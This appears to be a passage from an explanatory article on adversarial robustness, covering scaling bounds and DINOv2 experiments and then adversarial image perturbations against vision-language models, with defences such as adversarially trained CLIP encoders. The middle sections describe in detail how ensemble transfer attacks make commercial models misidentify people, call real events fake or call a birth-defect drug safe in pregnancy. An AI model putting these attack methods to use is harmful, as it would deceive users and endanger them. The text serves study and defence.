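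The bound applies only when a network fits the training labels closely enough to fit some of their random errors, so stopping training early can avoid it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives a bound of order √(n/p) without assuming isoperimetry. For MNIST, this bound falls to 1 at 60,000 parameters, compared with 47 million for the bound that assumes isoperimetry. The size a robust network needs therefore depends partly on whether real images satisfy isoperimetry.

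### From sensitivity to distance from the boundary

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because rescaling the network's scores changes the constant without moving the decision boundary. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves a version of the law for the average L2 distance from an image to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. Minimum-norm attacks measure nearly the same distance, except that they assign zero to images the network already misclassifies.

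They showed that this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)) for a classifier that fits its training data closely, when the number of inputs is large. A hundredfold increase in parameters therefore raises the upper bound on the average distance tenfold. As in Bubeck and Sellke's result, a network can fall short of the bound.

von Berg and colleagues also measured the distance in networks of different widths. They trained fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks of various widths on CIFAR-10. They used no adversarial training and compared only networks that reached at least 99% accuracy on their training images. Wider networks had decision boundaries farther from the images on average, and in some cases the increase levelled off.

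This is better evidence that size affects robustness than the 283-network study, because the networks in each comparison shared a design and training data. But the networks were small, and the fully connected ones classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The researchers estimated the distances with attacks, so the values are upper bounds. The researchers leave open whether size is sufficient for robustness, because other work proved that it is in one simplified model of training and showed that it is not in another.

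### Three sizes of DINOv2

DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers trained on 142 million unlabelled images. They convert an image into a list of numbers, called features, that other software can use for many tasks. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked three sizes of DINOv2 on image retrieval, which uses the features to find photographs of the same place. Each white-box attack took 50 steps to push the attacked image's features away from those of the original, within an L-infinity budget of 3/255. The table gives mean average precision, a retrieval score with a maximum of 100%. The last two attacks in the table are variants designed to transfer better to other networks or survive changes to the image.

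| Parameters | No attack | PGD | PGD with momentum | Structure-invariant attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 84.46% | 0.46% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 86 million | 88.17% | 0.46% | 0.50% | 0.87% |
| 300 million | 88.91% | 0.46% | 0.65% | 1.56% |

The largest network did no better than the smallest under PGD, and the differences under the other attacks were negligible. Belousov and colleagues conclude that greater capacity alone offers no protection. For classification, they tested only the smallest network, whose accuracy on a set of everyday photographs fell from 94.89% to zero under PGD.

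Testing at a single perturbation size can hide differences in the smallest perturbation that fools each network. If the small network fails at half a level and the large one at two levels, both will fail completely at three. The experiment therefore does not rule out some benefit from size, but it shows that a fourteenfold increase in parameters was not enough to withstand a change of three levels, which is below the size at which people detected most perturbations in the bird test.

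Larger networks did perform better under attack when Belousov and colleagues added dithering, a defence that rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. With three levels per colour, retrieval scores under the structure-invariant attack were 72.03%, 82.76% and 88.85%, from the smallest network to the largest. These attacks did not take the dithering into account, and the researchers reported adaptive attacks only for the smallest network. The larger networks also lost less accuracy when dithering was applied to clean images, so part of their advantage comes from handling degraded images better.

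### Changes made without access to the network

Larger networks seem better at handling many visible changes that nobody has optimised to fool them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested 36 networks on shifts in colour and brightness, geometric masks, inserted objects, blur, noise and artistic versions of objects. The changes had no size limit, and the researchers did not use the networks' gradients to choose them. Each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the average attack success rate by 13.4 percentage points.

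Larger networks are often trained on more data, and the two correlated at 0.59 in this sample. In a fit that included both, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the success rate by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only 0.5. This does not fully isolate the effect of size, because design and data quality also varied. However, the success rate also fell with size within the DINOv2 family, whose models were all trained on the same 142 million images.

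A low failure rate on these changes is weak evidence that fooling a network takes a large adversarial perturbation. A network may recognise a fox behind a grid of coloured shapes and still fail when an attacker uses its gradients to choose a much smaller change. The researchers suggest testing whether the trend holds for gradient-based attacks. It may not, because the 300-million-parameter version of DINOv2 had one of the lowest failure rates of the 36 networks, yet PGD reduced its retrieval score to 0.46% with changes of at most three levels.

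## 2023 to 2026: perturbations against vision-language models

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, contain an image network much like DINOv2. Researchers with access to one open model's weights could change its description of a photograph by altering each pixel value by at most one brightness level. Attackers who cannot see a model's weights, as with the commercial GPT and Claude models, usually need changes of 8 or 16 levels, although better attacks have lowered that number.

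### From image to embedding

The image network, called an encoder, is usually a vision transformer. It divides the image into patches and produces a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each patch and another for the whole image. With 16×16-pixel patches, a 224×224 image has 196 patch embeddings. A small connecting network converts the embeddings into a form the language model can process with the prompt. The language model receives no pixels, so a perturbation that changes the embeddings can change everything it writes about the image.

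CLIP is a common encoder, trained on captioned images to give each image and its caption similar embeddings. An attacker can therefore push an image's embedding towards that of another image or a phrase. *Robust CLIP* (2024) notes that two open vision-language models, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, connect an unmodified CLIP encoder to a language model. Anyone can download that encoder and compute its gradients.

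### White-box attacks on open models

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked a version of OpenFlamingo with 9 billion weights. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. To force a chosen sentence y, they used APGD to look for the perturbation δ that minimizes

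−Σ log p(yₗ | y₁, …, yₗ₋₁, x + δ)

The sum runs over the sentence's tokens, so minimizing it makes the whole sentence as probable as possible. To make the model give any incorrect description of an image, they maximized the same sum for a correct caption.

The second attack lowered the model's caption score from 84.0 to 9.6 at 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255. Correct captions randomly assigned to the wrong photographs score higher, at 3.0. Accuracy on one set of image questions fell from 34.7% to 1.9% at 1/255. People almost always missed perturbations of that size in the bird test.

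Forcing exact words was harder, and longer sentences needed larger perturbations. The model output "Please reset your password" for 52% of images at 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. For an eight-word false claim about vaccination, the rates were 4% and 84%. These attacks ran for 500 steps, the most Schlarmann and Hein could run at this scale. In a smaller test at 1/255, increasing the steps from 500 to 5,000 raised the success rate from 56% to 83%, so even these white-box results overstate the perturbation size needed.

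Some open models appear much more resistant. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports a targeted attack that succeeded on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B more than 45% of the time at larger budgets, but on Phi-3.5-Vision only about 2% of the time at every budget. The paper calls Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust. However, in 2018 Athalye and colleagues listed a success rate that does not rise with the budget as a warning sign that an attack is failing. A stronger attack may be needed to tell whether the model is robust or the attack is weak.

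### Why an attack on public encoders carries over

An attacker without the model's weights can compute the perturbation on several public encoders and hope that the closed model's encoder responds similarly. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang and colleagues did this with an ensemble of CLIP models. For a source image x and a target t, they used PGD to find the altered image x′ that maximizes

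Σ sim(fᵢ(x′), fᵢ(t)), with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Each fᵢ is one encoder, and sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The attack also varied the image slightly so that the perturbation would not depend on exact pixel positions.

Each encoder has peculiarities that the others lack, so a perturbation that works on several encoders has to use features they share, which the closed model may share too. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of using several encoders at a perturbation size of 16/255. With three CLIP encoders, their attack succeeded 44.5% of the time on GPT-5.4, 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. With one encoder, the rates were 6%, 23% and 14%.

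Turning on reasoning made almost no difference. The three-encoder attack succeeded 46.1% of the time on GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned on and 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the visual information before reasoning starts, so more reasoning cannot recover it.

*As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that attacking CLIP's image encoder could compromise several kinds of system built on it, but the attack was less effective when the system had to answer specific questions. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that perturbations that make a model misrecognize an image transfer much more reliably than those that carry hidden instructions.

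### Recognition by commercial models

Zhang and colleagues started with photographs of ten public figures and perturbed each one towards each of the other nine, which gave 90 images. The budget was 8/255, and each attack ran for 15,000 steps. They then asked four models to name the person in each image.

| Model | Named the attacker's choice | Failed to name the true person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |
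| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |

Hiding an identity was therefore much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. The second column has no baseline for unaltered photographs, so it may include some failures that the perturbation did not cause. The first column is less affected by this problem, since a model is unlikely to name the attacker's chosen identity by accident. At 4/255, the rate in the first column was near zero for every model, and at 16/255 it was much higher than at 8/255.

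GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse to identify people, so Zhang and colleagues gave them other tests. In one, the researchers perturbed eight photographs of well-documented historical events towards the phrase "fake news" and asked each model five times per photograph whether the event was real. GPT-5.4 called the events fake in 67.5% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%.

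Images with prominent text needed larger perturbations, probably because the models read text well. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 32/255 to make a package of Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes birth defects, pass for a prenatal supplement. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then said in all five trials that the product was safe to take during pregnancy, but Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the drug. With screenshots of news articles, the attack failed when it changed only the photograph but worked when it also changed the text. Even then, a model could answer correctly if the question directed it to the article's text.

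A perturbation of only 4/255 changed the result of one product comparison. All six models preferred an Apple Watch to a Samsung watch in the original photographs. After Zhang and colleagues perturbed the Apple Watch photograph towards a toy watch made of candy, most chose the Samsung. A comparison may be easier to change than the name a model gives an object, because the attack only has to make one product look slightly worse than the other. The test used a single pair of photographs, so it shows that 4/255 can be enough but not how often it is.

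### Success by budget on newer models

In larger tests, researchers perturb one photograph to try to make a model describe it as if it were a second, unrelated photograph. The model captions both the perturbed photograph and the second one, and another language model scores the similarity of the captions from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a threshold.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which matches local regions of the two images and fooled GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 more than 90% of the time. M-Attack crops a different part of the image at each step. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* found that the gradients from successive crops are almost perpendicular even where the crops overlap, which makes the attack inefficient. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from ten crops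 per step, which preserves what they share and cancels much of the rest. It also aims at several images similar to the target. The table compares the two attacks on models from 2026, using 100 pairs of images and a threshold of 0.3.

| Model | M-Attack, 4/255 | V2, 4/255 | M-Attack, 8/255 | V2, 8/255 | M-Attack, 16/255 | V2, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 13% | 23% | 44% | 40% | 68% |
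| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8% | 20% | 18% | 51% | 40% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6% | 19% | 12% | 49% | 24% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 24% | 57% | 75% | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 20% | 47% | 69% | 88% | 94% |

M-Attack-V2 did better at 8/255 than M-Attack at 16/255 on four of the five models. Small differences in the table mean little, because another run of M-Attack-V2 at 16/255 gave 60% for GPT-6 Astra and 76% for GPT-6 Luna. With 1,000 pairs, the rates for these two models were 53% and 61%.

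The definition of success also has a large effect on the measured success rate. At 16/255, 68% of GPT-6 Astra's captions counted as successes, but only 21% contained every keyword that people had chosen for the target image. When Yuan and colleagues raised the threshold for success from 0.3 to 0.5, their attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 75.4% to 44.5%. At the stricter threshold, the attack's average success rate across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash was 4% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255.

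*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 test that also used a threshold of 0.5. At 16/255, the paper's attack succeeded on 55.7% to 61.4% of 1,000 pairs for three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 24.5% to 32.3%, 66.9% and 55.3%, respectively. The new attack matches groups of patches as well as whole images, and varies brightness and colour during the search. Without those variations, its average success rate on six slightly older models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

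Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. With perturbations of 16/255, M-Attack-V2's success rate fell from 100% on GPT-5 with low reasoning effort to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Different language models judged the older and newer results, which may explain part of these changes but probably not why they went in opposite directions.

### Whether transfer requires larger patterns

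Zhang and colleagues observed that their perturbations often show traces of the target, even at 4/255 or 8/255, and that people may notice them in high-resolution images. When they optimized a random image to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", the result contained a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette and legible pieces of the words. They compared these visible traces to the recognizable content in attacks on adversarially trained classifiers, and suggested that the perturbations transfer because they represent concepts that many encoders share. M-Attack-V2's successful perturbations also contained clearer shapes from the target than its unsuccessful ones.

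Zhang and colleagues infer from this and the effect of the budget that strong transfer "appears to inherently require higher-magnitude patterns". Elsewhere in the paper, they say that less perceptible perturbations would probably also work, since they did not try to reduce visibility beyond limiting the L-infinity size.

The comparison between attacks supports the second view better. M-Attack-V2 at 8/255 changed values by about 6 levels (root mean square). AnyAttack, an older attack, changed them by about 14 levels at 16/255, yet succeeded less often on all five models in the table. In the ranking test described earlier, people picked AnyAttack's images at 16/255 far more often than M-Attack-V2's. A large, visible perturbation is therefore not enough for transfer, and earlier attacks needed such large perturbations in large part because their optimization was inefficient.

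*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that its attack succeeds more often when it puts more of the perturbation in the important regions of an image. At 16/255, its success rate was still at most 20% on GPT-4o and Gemini.

There is better evidence that transfer favours broad patterns than that it favours strong ones. Yuan and colleagues separated each gradient into coarse and fine patterns and weakened the fine ones, multiplying each pattern by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for the coarsest to 1 for the finest. This raised average success on six models from 62.8% to 69.0% without changing the budget. An exponent of 3 weakened the fine patterns too much and lowered average success to 53.5%, so some fine detail helps. The attack by Jia and colleagues also often still worked after processing that damages fine detail. Its average success fell from 85.5% to 80.3% after JPEG compression,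 and to 60.5% after each pixel took the median value of its 3×3 neighbourhood.

These results don't establish how small a transferable perturbation can be. At 4/255, the attack succeeded at most 20% of the time on the three GPT-6 models but more than half the time on Grok 4.7. A direct test would search for the smallest perturbation that fools a large ensemble of encoders, or add a penalty for visible changes, and then try the results on commercial models and on people.

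Vision-language models can sometimes detect the perturbations. Zhang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT a portrait next to its perturbed version, and all three treated the images as showing different people. When asked which image had been manipulated, they picked the perturbed one because of its visible noise, but they did not connect it with the original.

### The gap between transfer and white-box sizes

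The perturbation size needed in a transfer attack depends on the attacker's substitute encoders as well as on the target model. Suppose a perturbation of L2 size 1 in the most effective direction is just enough to change the model's answer. If the substitutes give a direction whose cosine similarity to that one is 0.1, the attacker needs a perturbation of size 10, as long as the model behaves roughly linearly. Better substitutes reduce this size without any change to the model.

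The 8 or 16 levels used against commercial models are therefore upper bounds, probably loose ones, on the smallest perturbation that would fool them. OpenFlamingo's captions collapsed at one level when the attacker had its weights, but the comparison is inexact because OpenFlamingo is an older and smaller model and the attacks had different goals. Attacking one open model with and without access to its weights, using the same target and definition of success, would measure the gap properly.

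Low transfer rates are also weak evidence of robustness. At 16/255, the attack by Yuan and colleagues succeeded on 87.1% of pairs for GLM-4.6V but only 28.0% for Gemma 3, both open models. Gemma 3 may be harder to fool, or its encoder may just differ more from the three CLIP substitutes. Outsiders could find out with a white-box attack because Gemma 3's weights are public, but they can't run one on GPT or Claude.

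### Adversarially trained encoders

Purifying images before they reach the encoder can stop ready-made transfer attacks. With heavy DiffPure purification, M-Attack-V2 succeeded only 6% to 8% of the time on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. At that strength, purification comes close to generating a new picture, which may lose details that users want to ask about. The attack was not designed to get past the purifier, so an adaptive attack might do much better.

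Adversarial training instead changes the encoder. An early method, TeCoA, adversarially perturbs ImageNet photographs and trains CLIP to keep matching them to the text for the correct category. This ties the encoder to ImageNet's categories. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the resulting overfitting led to FARE, a method that does not use labels.

*Robust CLIP* introduced FARE, which trains a new encoder f to reproduce the embeddings of the original encoder f₀ even when the image is under attack:

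min over f of E[ max over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of distance(f(x + δ), f₀(x)) ]

This is the usual min-max objective with embeddings in place of labels. Because δ = 0 is a permitted perturbation, the objective also keeps the embeddings of clean images close to the originals. LLaVA's language model was trained on the original embeddings, so the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the rest of LLaVA.

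The clean embeddings still shift somewhat because the same weights must also resist attack, which is harder when training allows larger perturbations. *Robust CLIP* trained encoders at 2/255 and 4/255. It reports that LLaVA with the 4/255 encoder resisted a targeted attack and still wrote good descriptions, whereas TeCoA preserved less of CLIP's original behaviour.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial training earlier, during CLIP's initial training to match images with text. It does so again when training LLaVA to follow instructions about images, so the language model also adapts to attacked inputs. The paper reports that this improves robustness over earlier methods and largely preserves usefulness. The method gives up FARE's main convenience because it has to train both the image encoder and the language model.

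*Robust CLIP* uses smaller perturbation budgets than the 8/255 and 16/255 common in transfer attacks. A robust encoder might still resist many of those larger perturbations, because attackers compute them on ordinary encoders and the perturbations may depend on features that adversarial training removes. A fair test would also include perturbations computed on robust encoders.
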